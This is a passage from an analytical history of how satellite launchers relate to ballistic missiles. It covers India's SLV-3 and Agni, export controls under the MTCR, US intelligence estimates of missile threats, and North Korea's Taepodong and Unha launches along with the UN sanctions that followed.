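There is also evidence that India did not plan its satellite launcher as a missile. Mistry (2001) writes in *The Geostrategic Implications of India's Space Program* that ISRO under Sarabhai and Dhawan opposed military uses of its projects. ISRO's sounding rockets could in theory have become short-range missiles, but the defence laboratories developed their own, the Prithvi, from the engine of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. A solid-fuel launcher can be a sign that a country wants to keep a missile option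 open, but ISRO had a technical reason to prefer solid fuel, since solid motors were easier for beginners than liquid engines.

Milhollin argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that no country had ever paid for long-range rockets simply to explore space, and that the SLV-3's satellites were little more than flight monitors. He was right about the satellites, since Rohini's instruments mostly measured the rocket that carried it. But a country's first launcher has to be tested before anyone trusts it with a valuable payload. Japan had reached orbit in 1970 with its own solid-fuel rocket and built no long-range missile afterwards, and ISRO went on to launch satellites that monitor crops, forests and water. The evidence fits a real space programme, not a disguise, though its leaders knew that it gave the government the option of building a missile.

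### Kalam's move and the Agni flight

Kalam left ISRO in February 1982 to direct missile work at the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO). Only about a dozen ISRO scientists went with him, according to Mistry. In July 1983 the government approved a programme of five missiles with an initial budget of about $130 million. The SLV-3's first-stage motor, which held nine tonnes of solid propellant, was a more important transfer than the scientists. Kalam put it underneath a liquid-fuel stage derived from the Prithvi and called the resulting missile Agni.

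Agni flew on 22 May 1989 and travelled about 1,000 km. Its designers aimed for about 2,400 km with a one-tonne payload. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi called it "an R&D vehicle, not a weapons system", but added that it gave India the option of delivering non-nuclear weapons at long range. Officials described the project as a "technology demonstrator" for re-entry.

That description was partly true. The SLV-3 had what its engineers called a heat shield, but it was only a nose cover that protected the satellite during ascent. Agni needed a shield that could survive re-entry, and engineers had gained no practice with one from the SLV-3. The 1989 flight tested such a shield, which supports the view that building a satellite launcher does not develop re-entry technology. Indian engineers probably drew on the space programme for the shield's materials, since German specialists had been training them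 in heat-resistant composites from the mid-1970s.

The origin of Agni's guidance is less certain. The SLV-3's open-loop system could not correct a drift off course, and Agni used a better one. Milhollin noticed that a German-Indian project for guiding payloads in space had advanced in parallel with ISRO's work on rocket guidance, and that both used processors from the same Motorola family. He concluded that Agni's guidance system came from German engineering. The similarities suggest a link, but he had no document that described Agni's own system.

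The two lower stages of the SLV-3, India's first satellite launcher, gave the country a medium-range missile in everything but guidance and re-entry vehicle. A rough calculation from the stage weights that Maharaj reprints shows that, with a one-tonne warhead, these stages would gain about 4.3 km/s between them. Gravity and drag might take 0.7 km/s of that. The remaining 3.6 km/s is enough for about 1,500 km by the minimum-speed formula, and Mistry gives the same range for the SLV-3 as a missile. The SLV-3 also lacked the weak upper stages that handicap many launchers as missiles. Its second stage pushed about six tonnes with nearly 20 tonnes of thrust and burned out in 40 seconds.

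India tested Agni again in 1992, when the flight failed, and in 1994. India then stopped testing, partly under American pressure. FAS's *Agni* dates the formal suspension to the end of 1995, while Mistry dates it to an announcement in December 1996. A parliamentary committee explained that the demonstration had met its aims and that the government could decide later whether to build a missile from it. The committee was officially describing a hedge, though by then it involved a missile rather than a satellite launcher.

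The government made that decision after its nuclear tests of May 1998. Agni-II flew 2,000 km in April 1999 and later entered service. Crews could launch it in about 15 minutes, while the first Agni had needed almost half a day. It kept the SLV-3's first stage, and ISRO built its new solid-fuel second stage. This contradicts what Kalam told Maharaj in 2009, that the space programme had nothing to do with missiles.

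### "No country has converted a satellite launcher"

In a study of Iran's launchers, Elleman and his colleague Mark Fitzpatrick concluded from cases like these that "no country has converted a satellite launcher into a long-range ballistic missile", as quoted by the space news site SpaceWatch.Global. Others often repeat the claim more loosely, saying that no country has ever turned a launcher into a missile.

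The loose form of the claim is false. India took the largest stage of a working satellite launcher, used it in the Agni missile, tested the missile and deployed an improved version. The only way to exclude Agni is to argue that one stage is not a launcher. That is true, but it would not make the missile less of a threat to a neighbour within its range.

Still, no country is known to have turned a satellite launcher into an ICBM. India reused one stage of its launcher, and the resulting Agni missiles had medium range. Elleman and Fitzpatrick wrote "long-range", so Agni does not refute their claim if they meant intercontinental.

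Their explanation does not apply as widely as their claim. They objected that launchers have upper-stage engines better suited to reaching orbit than to a warhead's path, and that big rockets need long preparation on a fixed pad. Both objections apply to the liquid-fuel launchers they were studying, but the SLV-3 had strong upper stages and was light enough to move. It could not serve as an ICBM because it was too small. The record is also short, because the Soviet Union, the United States and China had their missiles first and did not need to convert a launcher, and Japan did not want a missile. Very few countries both had a launcher first and wanted a long-range missile, and one of them, India, did reuse its launcher. Elleman himself later warned, in a report covered by the Emirati newspaper The National, that Iran's Revolutionary Guards could turn their satellite launchers to missile use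 within five to ten years.

### The ICBM that was supposed to come from the PSLV

India's next generation of launchers was much more powerful. The Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV), which first reached orbit in 1994, weighs about 275 tonnes, and its first-stage motor holds 130 tonnes of solid propellant. American intelligence agencies wrote in a December 2001 National Intelligence Estimate that India could convert it into an ICBM "within a year or two of a decision to do so".

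In *U.S. Space Aid to India* (2006), Richard Speier, a former Pentagon official who had helped negotiate the MTCR, collected two decades of reports about an Indian ICBM called Surya. Most of them described a three-stage missile whose two lower stages would come from the PSLV. The reported ranges ran from 5,000 to 20,000 km. Speier argued that a 12,000 km version made sense only as a weapon against the United States, and that Washington should not assist India's launcher programme.

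Speier himself acknowledged the main weakness of such a missile. At up to 275 tonnes, it would be hard to hide or harden, and would invite attack in a crisis. He said it would be about three times as heavy as any American or Russian ICBM, but he overlooked Russia's SS-18, which weighs roughly 210 tonnes. Russia, however, kept the SS-18 in hardened silos and had many other missiles to protect it from a first strike. Mistry had reached a similar conclusion in 2001. He estimated that the PSLV could theoretically fly 8,000 km as a missile, but that its first two stages alone would weigh about 170 tonnes, far more than most ICBMs. The strap-on boosters would also make it too wide for a truck or railway wagon.

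In a footnote, Speier considered an alternative, a lighter solid-fuel missile 1.8 m in diameter that might be mobile. He thought it made far more military sense, but discounted it because only one enthusiastic author had described it, while the PSLV already existed. But Mistry had reported five years earlier that DRDO was considering a booster of that diameter for the Agni-3.

India chose to build lighter missiles. Agni-III, with new motors about 2 m wide, made its first test flight in July 2006, a few months after Speier's article. Agni-V added a third stage and first flew in April 2012. It weighs around 50 tonnes, burns solid fuel in all three stages and travels in a canister on a truck. Officials told the press it could carry 1.5 tonnes for 5,000 km. That range covers China and is just short of the 5,500 km minimum for an ICBM.

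The limit on range seems to have been political. According to NTI's *India Missile Chronology* (2011), the government adopted a voluntary limit of about 5,000 km in 2006. In June 2011 the head of the air force called for a missile with a range of at least 10,000 km, and DRDO proposed lifting the limit so that it could build one.

Speier was right that India would extend the range of its missiles and that skills from its launchers would help, but he was wrong about the rocket, since no PSLV stage is known to have been used in a missile. The only Indian missiles clearly derived from launcher hardware are the shorter-range Agnis built on the SLV-3's first stage. The intelligence agencies' estimate is harder to judge because it depended on a decision that India never took. A conditional estimate of this kind can stay true for decades without predicting whether anything will happen. A government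 that can build a better missile from scratch has little reason to convert a large launcher, so the danger of conversion is greatest while the launcher is small and the missile programme is weak, as in India in 1982.

### Israel, Iraq, South Africa and Brazil

Israel flew its missile before its satellite launcher. The Jericho II was in flight tests by 1987, and the Shavit put the first Israeli satellite into orbit in September 1988. Most outside analysts believe that Shavit's lower stages are the Jericho II's. Israel announces its satellites but does not discuss its missiles. Researchers at the London think tank IISS (2024) nevertheless named Israel alongside Iran as a state that had pursued longer-range missiles "under the guise of building SLVs".

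The Jericho II cannot have been derived from Israel's Shavit launcher, because the missile came first. The Jericho III, which Israel probably first tested in 2008, might have been. Some analysts trace its motors to Shavit, and outside estimates of its range run from about 4,800 to 6,500 km. If the motors did come from Shavit and the higher range is correct, Israel has come closer than India to making an ICBM from a launcher. The evidence is too thin to settle the question, which is the main reason to say that no country "is known to" have done so.

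Iraq made little effort to hide its missile work. On 5 December 1989 it launched Al-Abid, a large rocket with a first stage of five clustered boosters developed from the Soviet Scud, a short-range missile. Officials announced a satellite launcher and, within days, a missile with a range of 2,000 km. The upper stages on that flight were probably dummies, and Al-Abid never flew again. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council limited Iraq to missiles with a range of 150 km, and inspectors dismantled the programme.

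South Africa's RSA rockets began as missiles to carry the country's nuclear weapons. They closely resembled Israel's, and Israeli engineers probably helped to build them. The RSA-3 made three suborbital flights between June 1989 and November 1990. By then the government was giving up its nuclear weapons, so it tried to find another use for the rocket by presenting it as a commercial satellite launcher. It attracted few customers and the United States strongly opposed it, so the government cancelled it in 1993.

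Brazil came closest to repeating the Indian pattern but did not complete it. Its air force developed the VLS launcher from the Sonda sounding rockets, while Brazilian companies worked on missiles that never entered service. Under foreign pressure, Brazil curbed its missile work but kept the launcher. VLS launches failed in 1997 and 1999. In August 2003 a third rocket caught fire on its pad and killed 21 people. Brazil ended the project in 2016 without reaching orbit.

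The Arms Control Association lists ten states that have produced or flight-tested missiles with ranges above 1,000 km, including India and Israel but not Iraq, South Africa or Brazil. War ended Iraq's programme, a change of policy ended South Africa's, and Brazil chose the launcher over the missile. An observer in 1990 could not have told from the existence of a launcher project alone which of the five would end up with a missile.

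### The export rules

Suppliers responded to this uncertainty with export rules that did not depend on the buyer's purpose. The seven governments that announced the MTCR in April 1987 had been applying it informally since 1985. Speier recalled that they argued for a year and a half before agreeing to treat launchers as strictly as missiles, because the hardware, technology and factories were interchangeable.

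The threshold of 500 kg and 300 km reflects the weight of a simple early nuclear warhead and the distances in a regional war. Governments are to refuse exports of rockets above this threshold, with few exceptions, whether the buyer calls them missiles, launchers or sounding rockets. They are never to export factories for making them. Even a small satellite launcher can exceed the threshold. The SLV-3 carried a 35 kg satellite, but its two lower stages could have sent a tonne about 1,500 km.

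The guidelines also include an assurance to space agencies that the rules are "not designed to impede national space programs or international cooperation in such programs", provided that the programmes could not contribute to the delivery of weapons of mass destruction. Almost any launcher could contribute, so the condition removes much of the assurance. In practice the wording protects satellites, launch services and scientific data more than it protects rockets.

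The first big test of the export rules involved India. In 1990, within weeks of the United States passing a law on missile sanctions, the Soviet Union agreed to sell ISRO cryogenic upper-stage engines, which burn deep-cooled propellants, and the technology to make them. In 1992 Washington imposed sanctions on ISRO and on Glavkosmos, the Russian seller. In 1993 Moscow agreed to deliver a small number of engines without the production technology, and the United States lifted the sanctions on Russia.

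Cryogenic engines were an odd export to oppose, because they are poorly suited to missiles. Speier could point to press reports that India might put one on Surya, but India never did. The rules applied anyway, because they cover stages that could be used in a rocket above the regime's threshold, whether or not such stages would be practical for an army. This spares officials from having to judge intentions, but it also restricts technology that few missile makers would choose.

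Mistry estimated that when ISRO was denied an item, making it at home typically took five years and added about 10% to expenditure. He concluded that the regime delayed India's projects but stopped none of them. The delay was longer for the cryogenic engine, which ISRO first flew successfully on a launcher in 2014. He gives the regime some of the credit for curbing missile work in Argentina, South Africa and Brazil, which were less determined or more exposed to pressure.

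The MTCR restricts exports but not what a country builds at home. Members of the Hague Code of Conduct, which 93 states signed in November 2002, promise restraint in their own programmes and publish yearly declarations about their launchers and missiles. The code has no inspectors or penalties, and Iran, Israel, North Korea and China have not joined. Later UN resolutions on North Korea and Iran went further than either arrangement because they addressed the launches themselves.

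The United States removed several ISRO and DRDO units from its list of restricted buyers in January 2011. India, once a target of the export rules, joined both the Hague Code and the MTCR in June 2016, when Agni-II was in service and Agni-V was being tested. Critics such as Speier had warned that exceptions for a friendly country would lead to demands for more exceptions.

American policy became more flexible again in 2025. In January the Biden administration gave officials more room to approve exports of launchers, missiles and large drones to close partners, case by case. In September the Trump administration decided to review exports of large drones the way it reviews exports of crewed aircraft. Neither administration rewrote the guidelines, which still put satellite launchers in the same category as ballistic missiles.

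## 1998 and 1999: North Korea's first satellite attempt and the American estimates

Export officials could treat every satellite launcher as a missile, whatever the buyer intended, but American intelligence analysts could not. Congress and the president wanted to know which states would be able to strike the United States and how much warning there would be. The analysts' answers, given in National Intelligence Estimates, the joint written judgements of the US intelligence agencies, changed a great deal between 1995 and 1999, partly because of a small rocket that North Korea launched in 1998.

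### How much warning to expect

The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), a secret estimate that the agency released with redactions in 2024, covered 18 countries. It concluded that no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. It gave the Taepodong-2, a North Korean missile still in development, a possible range of 4,000 to 6,000 km, enough to hit parts of Alaska and the westernmost Hawaiian islands.

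Analysts also expected seven to 15 years of warning before deployment. The summary for the president, which Lindsay and O'Hanlon reprinted in *Defending America*, put the time from first flight test to deployment at five years or more. Analysts expected to see other signs, mainly work on engines, two to ten years before that first flight.

The analysts wrote that a launcher programme in a hostile state with nuclear ambitions would be "a key indicator" of a possible ICBM. But they thought almost no country then seeking nuclear weapons would be able to develop a launcher within 15 years, even with substantial foreign help. They considered buying one a poor shortcut to an ICBM, since the buyer would have to fit new guidance and a re-entry vehicle to an unfamiliar rocket. They saw the re-entry vehicle as less of an obstacle than Elleman later did, and expected any state that could build the rest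 of an ICBM to manage a crude one.

After President Clinton vetoed a bill to deploy a national missile defence, Republican senators accused him of using the estimate as a pretext. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the analysts had overstated their certainty. The CIA's *Independent Panel Review* (1996), by an outside panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, reported that nobody had distorted the analysis to suit a policy. The panel called it "foolish" to have given Alaska and Hawaii so little attention, but thought the case against expecting a home-built ICBM threat before 2010 was even stronger than the analysts had shown. It also told the agencies to set up a team to look for approaches they did not expect an adversary to take.

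Congress then appointed a nine-member commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. Its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998), published on 15 July, was unanimous. The members judged that a state with a well-developed industry for Scud-type missiles could fly a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to, and that the United States might not know of the decision for several of those years. They reasoned that foreign help was easy to get, that governments were hiding more of their work, and that a state that wanted only to frighten the United States would accept a handful of inaccurate and unreliable missiles. They added that if such a state also cut its tests short or ran them in another country, the United States might have "little or no warning" (reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Missile Controversies*).

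The commission and the agencies were partly measuring different periods. The commission counted from a government's decision to its first flight, while the agencies counted from the first visible signs to deployment. They disagreed in substance about whether outsiders would see the engine work between the decision and the first flight. On 24 August, a week before North Korea launched its rocket, General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to a senator that the chiefs remained confident that the agencies could warn of a home-built ICBM.

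### The flight of 31 August 1998

American analysts had followed this rocket for years and called it the Taepodong-1. They expected a two-stage missile, made of a Scud on top of North Korea's medium-range Nodong, that could carry 500 to 1,500 kg between 1,500 and 3,000 km. In 1995 some of them thought it might fly at any time and enter service within a year or two of a successful test. Others, who came closer, expected a first flight around 1997 and suspected that the rocket was only meant to test staging.

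The rocket stood about 26 m tall and weighed about 33 tonnes. It took off eastward from North Korea's north-east coast, dropped its first stage into the Sea of Japan and crossed Japan at a height of more than 200 km. The second stage fell into the Pacific, between 1,300 and 1,650 km from the pad by different estimates. A small third stage then fired, carrying a satellite that outside analysts put at about 6 kg, but it failed while still burning. A few days later North Korea announced that the satellite was in orbit, but no other country found it there.

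The path over Japan alarmed the Japanese public and government, who had received no warning. At 200 km the rocket was in space, where states had accepted since Sputnik that satellites could pass over other countries. The danger came from the stages, which fell into seas that ships and aircraft cross. The flight also showed that the lower two stages could carry a weapon to any part of Japan. That December the Japanese government decided to build its own reconnaissance satellites.

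The launch direction was weak evidence of the rocket's purpose. A launcher that heads east from North Korea gains about 0.35 km/s from the Earth's rotation, so a genuine satellite programme would choose that path. A missile test of the same range would also have had to pass over another country. The 1995 analysts had considered it a severe constraint that North Korea could not test its longer missiles without flying over Russia, China, South Korea or Japan. A satellite launch gave the government a reason to fly over one of them anyway.

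### From missile to launcher

Robert Walpole, the national intelligence officer responsible for missiles, described the US intelligence agencies' change of mind to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1999). The agencies called the rocket a missile for the first couple of days, and learned of its third stage only a few days after the flight. A medium-range missile did not need that stage, but an attempt to reach orbit would explain it. Walpole thought the episode showed how little missiles and satellite launchers differ.

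The agencies remained concerned about the rocket despite its new name. In a speech that December, *North Korea's Taepo Dong Launch and Some Implications*, Walpole (1998) said that the first two stages had worked as intended, which amounted to a successful test of a medium-range missile with a range of about 2,000 km. He added that if North Korea repaired the third stage, the rocket could carry a small payload more than 5,500 km, though very inaccurately. The launch was probably a genuine attempt to orbit a satellite, but it also taught missile engineers something, and a one-word label for the rocket could hardly convey both.

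Walpole also said that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had launched its first satellite on what the agencies considered an ICBM. He was right about Explorer 1 but wrong about Sputnik.

The flight was evidence against both sides of the argument over warning. The agencies and the outside experts who studied the same intelligence had all missed the third stage, which supported the Rumsfeld Commission's view that governments could hide important work. But the agencies had known for years that the programme existed, and Walpole estimated that North Korea had taken about ten years from its decision to seek an ICBM to this first flight, compared with the five years allowed by the commission's rule.

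### What a state could do and what it was likely to do

The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) is the public version of the next estimate, which Walpole supervised. Earlier estimates had covered only what a state was likely to do, and the Rumsfeld Commission only what it could do. Walpole's team covered both. It found more agreement about what states could do than about what they intended, because capability depended on factories and past performance. Walpole told the senators that his analysts' "could" dates were probably even earlier than the commission's.

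One intelligence agency dissented within the estimate. Its analysts thought that focusing so heavily on the missiles states could build gave implausible ones more credence than they deserved.

The team also began to count a missile as a new threat from its first flight test instead of from its deployment. It argued that China had deterred others with about 20 ICBMs, and that a weaker state might be satisfied with one or two missiles after a single successful test.

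The analysts now judged that a state with its own space launcher could convert it into an ICBM fairly quickly, with little or no chance that outsiders would notice before the first flight. A satellite programme would let engineers test the whole booster and, in most cases, the guidance system, which they would then reprogramme for a missile's path. They could not pass off a warhead's re-entry as part of a space launch, but they could build a re-entry vehicle and store it untested. The analysts thought a blunt, stable design might well survive re-entry, though its owners would trust it less than a tested one. They also acknowledged that many launchers would be cumbersome and vulnerable as weapons.

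This was less of a reversal than it looked. The pessimistic passage in the 1995 estimate was about a launcher that a state had bought, while the 1999 analysts were mostly concerned with one that its owners had built and understood. For purchased launchers, they still expected a few years' warning if anyone detected the sale.

For example, they estimated that a converted Taepodong-1 with a working third stage and a re-entry vehicle could reach the United States, but that the re-entry vehicle's structure would take up about two-thirds of the payload. The remaining third would be too little for an early nuclear weapon, though it could hold a chemical or biological agent. By one outside estimate, the three-stage rocket could carry about 50 kg over 6,000 km, which would leave roughly 17 kg for the weapon.

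The rocket would also have been very inaccurate, because its third stage had no guidance and held its direction by spinning. If such a stage adds 3 km/s while pointing one degree off, a warhead with a range of 10,000 km lands about 50 km to one side of its target. The analysts thought it was unlikely to hit even a large city. They also thought North Korea was unlikely to pursue this conversion and much more likely to arm the larger Taepodong-2. They now believed the Taepodong-2 could carry a light payload to the western half of the United States with two stages, and several hundred kilograms anywhere in the country with three.

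### Did the threat grow, or did the standards change?

Joseph Cirincione, who directed nuclear policy work at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, at first called the 1999 estimate "sober" and "balanced". In the same article, *Ballistic Missile Threat Evolves* (Cirincione, 1999), he complained that the analysts had left out political change. His criticism was much sharper by the following spring. In *Assessing the Assessment* (Cirincione, 2000), he argued that the agencies had lowered their standards in three ways, which explained almost all of the difference from earlier estimates:

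- They gave new weight to what a state could do, where they had previously judged only what was likely.
- They counted a threat to any part of the 50 states, where the 1995 estimate had counted only the 48 contiguous ones. Cirincione put the difference at about 5,000 km of range, the distance from Seattle to the far end of the Aleutian Islands.
- They dated a threat from the first flight test, about five years earlier than deployment by their own former reckoning.

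He cited India's Agni missiles, which had still not entered production, as evidence that a first test was a long way from a usable weapon. He also thought the word "could" was dangerously vague, since some readers take it to mean a remote possibility and others a forecast. Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, proved him right at Walpole's hearing. Walpole testified that a converted Taepodong-1 could carry a light payload if it had a working third stage and a re-entry vehicle that North Korea had never shown, and Helms concluded that North Korea was "a threat now".

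Defenders of the new method replied that poor states did not build missiles the way the superpowers had. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out in *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* (Spencer, 1999) that Pakistan had responded to India's Agni-II test in April 1999 with two missile tests within days. He argued that Pakistan could respond so quickly because its missiles were based on proven Chinese and North Korean designs. Spencer thought the 1999 estimate was a great improvement but preferred the Rumsfeld Commission's report, partly because the commission had considered tests in third countries.

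Some of Spencer's evidence was weak. He offered China as proof that launchers easily become ICBMs, but China had developed the missiles first. He credited the 1999 analysts with discovering the missile potential of launchers, though their predecessors had already called it a key indicator. Pakistan's example applied only to shorter-range missiles, since nobody was selling ICBMs to copy. His main point about testing has held up better. In November 2017 North Korea declared its nuclear force complete after a single flight of its newest ICBM, the Hwasong-15, as the 1999 analysts had said a weaker state might.

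Cirincione was right that the new standards made the threat look closer, but "almost all" overstates their effect. The third stage was new evidence that changed analysts' estimates of the Taepodong-2's range. Counting Alaska and Hawaii corrected what the Gates panel had already called a mistake. The focus on what states could do is harder to defend, because readers who remember only the alarming possibilities in such an estimate learn very little about what to expect.

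### The forecasts against the record to 2015

The 1999 analysts looked ahead 15 years, and their forecasts can be set beside what happened.

| State | What analysts said it could do | What they thought likely | By the end of 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea | Convert the Taepodong-1 to carry a light payload to the United States | A Taepodong-2 test in 1999, probably as a launcher, unless politics delayed it; an ICBM threat by 2015 | First Taepodong-2 flight in 2006; first satellite in orbit in 2012; no flight of a declared ICBM until 2017 |
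| Iran | Test an ICBM with a light payload within a few years, or with several hundred kilograms between 2005 and 2010 | A launcher test by 2010; for an ICBM, views from "very likely before 2015" to less than an even chance | First satellite in orbit in 2009; no ICBM test |
| Iraq | Test an ICBM between 2005 and 2010, depending on foreign help | Views from "unlikely before 2015" to "likely before 2015" | An American-led invasion removed the government in 2003; no ICBM test |

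The best forecast was for Iran's launcher, which arrived when predicted. But the analysts had expected a rocket that Iran could convert into a missile able to carry several hundred kilograms to the United States. The rocket that launched Iran's first satellite, which weighed only 27 kg, was probably too small to do that.

On ICBMs, the more cautious analysts were right about both Iran and Iraq. The published range of judgments for Iran was so wide that almost no outcome could have proved the estimate as a whole wrong. For North Korea, the answer depends on whether a satellite launcher counts as an ICBM. By 2015 nobody had seen a declared North Korean ICBM fly, but analysts who treated a satellite launcher as a potential ICBM could say that the threat had arrived in 2012.

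North Korea never armed the Taepodong-1. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, told Congress in 2003 that it had no information to suggest that North Korea intended to deploy the rocket, and regarded it as a test bed for multi-stage rockets. Nobody tried to convert it, so the claim that North Korea could have done so remains untested.

The 1999 analysts had also judged their predecessors rather generously, saying that analysts in 1994 had correctly projected when North Korea would have a rocket with the potential for intercontinental range. But the 1994 analysts had expected a different rocket. The third stage of the one that flew failed, and the rocket could not carry enough weight for a nuclear weapon.

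The much-criticised 1995 estimate did better on its main forecast than either of its successors. No new country acquired a missile that could threaten the 48 states by 2010. The estimate was wrong about launchers, since North Korea came close to orbit within three years and Iran reached it within 14. The main forecast's success was also partly luck, because diplomacy held North Korea back for some of the period. The Rumsfeld Commission's five-year rule is hard to test without knowing when a government made its decision, but none of the three states had flown an ICBM five years after the report. In his 2003 article *Rumsfeld Reprise*, Thielmann accused the commission of preferring highly unlikely worst cases to the considered views of intelligence professionals.

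### The moratorium

The 1999 analysts had left diplomacy out of their estimate, and it was out of date within weeks. On 17 September 1999, eight days after its publication, the United States announced that it would ease sanctions on North Korea in return for a pledge not to test long-range missiles. On 24 September North Korea announced a moratorium on missile tests while talks continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence Estimate Warns of Rising Missile Threats*. Spencer predicted that North Korea might get round the moratorium by sending a Taepodong-2 to Iran or Pakistan for testing, but no such flight is known.

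The pledge raised the question of whether a satellite launch would break it. In a joint statement of October 2000, North Korea promised not to launch long-range missiles "of any kind" during the talks, which the United States took to include satellite launchers. That July, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, had suggested to Vladimir Putin that North Korea might give up its long-range rockets if other countries launched its satellites. Such a deal would have shown how much the satellites themselves mattered to Kim, but Clinton left office before the United States and North Korea agreed on one.

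North Korea extended the moratorium in 2002 but declared in March 2005 that it no longer felt bound by it. It first tested the Taepodong-2 in July 2006, seven years later than the agencies had expected.

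## 2006 to early 2016: North Korea's Unha launches

Since the mid-1990s, American analysts had expected the Taepodong-2 to become an ICBM, but North Korea never put it into service as a missile. After the Taepodong-2 failed in July 2006, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket of about the same size four times. It called the rocket Unha, or "galaxy", for the first three flights. In 2016 it used the name of its satellites, Kwangmyongsong, though the rocket was almost certainly another Unha-3. Each flight carried a satellite, but American officials went on calling the rocket the Taepodong-2.

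The rocket's purpose was unclear from the start. Elleman traces the satellite programme to a 1993 speech in which Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, told his party that North Korea should join the spacefaring nations. But in February 1994 American spy satellites found two large rocket bodies at a research centre near Pyongyang, so engineers had probably begun work on a launcher, a missile or both before the speech.

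### Five launches

| Date (local) | Declared purpose | Warning given | Path | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 July 2006 | None | None | Unclear | Exploded after about 42 seconds |
| 5 April 2009 | Communications satellite | Aviation and shipping bodies | East, over northern Japan | Third stage failed |
| 13 April 2012 | Earth observation satellite | Aviation and shipping bodies; foreign visitors at the site | South, over the Yellow Sea | Failed after about 100 seconds |
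| 12 December 2012 | Earth observation satellite | Aviation and shipping bodies | South, passing east of the Philippines | Satellite in orbit, but tumbling and silent |
| 7 February 2016 | Earth observation satellite | Sailors and pilots told where stages would fall | South, as in 2012 | Satellite in orbit |

North Korea fired six other missiles within 14 hours of the 2006 Taepodong-2 launch. A month earlier, an international consortium had cancelled the two nuclear power reactors it was building there. Elleman thinks the salvo was a political message. The Taepodong-2 exploded too early for anyone to tell whether it was heading for orbit, and North Korea released no pictures of it.

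In February 2009 North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. In March it joined the Outer Space Treaty and the convention on registering space objects, and told the UN's aviation and shipping agencies where the first two stages would fall. David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology point out in *A post-launch examination of the Unha-2* (2009) that North Korea had never given such warnings before. The rocket crossed northern Japan at a height of about 400 km. The first stage fell 540 km from the pad and the second about 3,200 km away, both inside the announced zones but near the edges closest to the pad. The third stage apparently never fired. North Korea declared the satellite in orbit anyway, as it had in 1998.

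The 2012 launches used a new site, Sohae, on the west coast, from which a rocket can fly south over the sea and avoid Japan's main islands. Before the April launch, North Korea let foreign visitors inspect the Unha-3 and a model of its satellite, but did not let them watch the lift-off. The launch failed, and the first stage fell into the sea 165 km west of Seoul, according to American military figures reported in *North Korea may have aborted launch* (Kim, 2012). This time North Korea admitted the failure within hours.

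Wright suggested to Kim that the launch crew might have ended the April flight on purpose because of a staging problem. South Korean investigators later found that the first stage of the December rocket had flight-termination antennas. If the April rocket had them too, a deliberate abort was possible, but nobody has confirmed one.

According to a North Korean announcement cited in *CNS Experts Available for Comment on North Korea's Rocket Launch* (Lewis, Wolfsthal and colleagues, 2012), the December rocket put its satellite into orbit about nine and a half minutes after lift-off. The target was a sun-synchronous orbit, in which a satellite passes over each place at the same local time every day. To reach it without flying over populated land, the third stage had to turn sideways. This is good evidence that North Korea wanted a satellite in orbit, because the turn reduces the speed the rocket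 can reach and would serve no purpose in a warhead test.

In 38 North's *North Korea's Space Launch* (2016), aerospace engineer John Schilling found that the 2016 launch closely matched that of December 2012 in its rocket, announced impact zones and orbit. The main difference was that the first stage seemed to explode after it separated. Leftover propellant might have caused this, but South Korea's navy had salvaged the 2012 stage, and Schilling suspected that North Korea had destroyed this one deliberately to prevent another recovery.

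### Why the UN treated a satellite launch as a missile launch

After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea launch no more ballistic missiles and required it to suspend all activities related to its missile programme. The wording left room for argument about whether the resolution covered satellite launches. When the Unha-2 flew in April 2009, the Council issued only a statement by its president, which said the launch contravened resolution 1718.

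North Korea tested a second nuclear weapon in May 2009, and in June the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1874, which prohibited "any launch using ballistic missile technology". The Unha's first stage runs on engines from the Nodong missile, so launching it broke the rule whatever it carried. Resolution 2087 of January 2013 condemned the December 2012 launch as a violation of both earlier resolutions and repeated the ban. In March 2016 resolution 2270 stated that the ban applied even if North Korea called the rocket a satellite launcher.

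North Korea appealed to the Outer Space Treaty, which leaves all states free to explore and use space. But the treaty requires them to do so in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter, which places a member's duty to carry out Security Council decisions above its obligations under other treaties. North Korea also registered its 2012 satellite. In response, the UN Secretary-General wrote that registration "does not confer legality or legitimacy" on the launch. The UN Panel of Experts, which the Council had set up to monitor sanctions, recorded this reply in its *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2013).

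North Korea could fairly complain that other countries launch satellites on rockets descended from missiles without breaking any rule. The Security Council had singled it out because of its nuclear tests. Like the MTCR, the ban meant that officials did not have to judge intentions. But it also gave North Korea little reason to make its launches more open, because advance notice, foreign visitors and a satellite in orbit did not make a launch any more legal.

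The same ambiguity ruined an agreement with the United States. In the "Leap Day deal" of 29 February 2012, the United States offered food aid, and North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear tests, uranium enrichment and "long-range missile launches". The two governments' separate statements did not mention satellites. North Korea's promise in 2000 had been broader, covering missiles "of any kind". American officials said they had warned North Korea during the talks that a satellite launch would end the deal. About two weeks after the deal, North Korea announced the April launch to mark the centenary of Kim Il Sung's birth. The United States then cancelled the food aid, and the deal collapsed within about six weeks of its announcement.

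Elleman argued in 2013 that governments should condemn satellite launches but save sanctions for nuclear tests and long-range missile flights. He noted that North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon on 12 February, three weeks after the UN Security Council, in resolution 2087, punished it for a satellite launch. The timing does not prove that the punishment provoked the test. The UN Panel of Experts defended sanctions because it thought they had probably delayed the nuclear and missile programmes considerably.

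### Taking the Unha-3 apart

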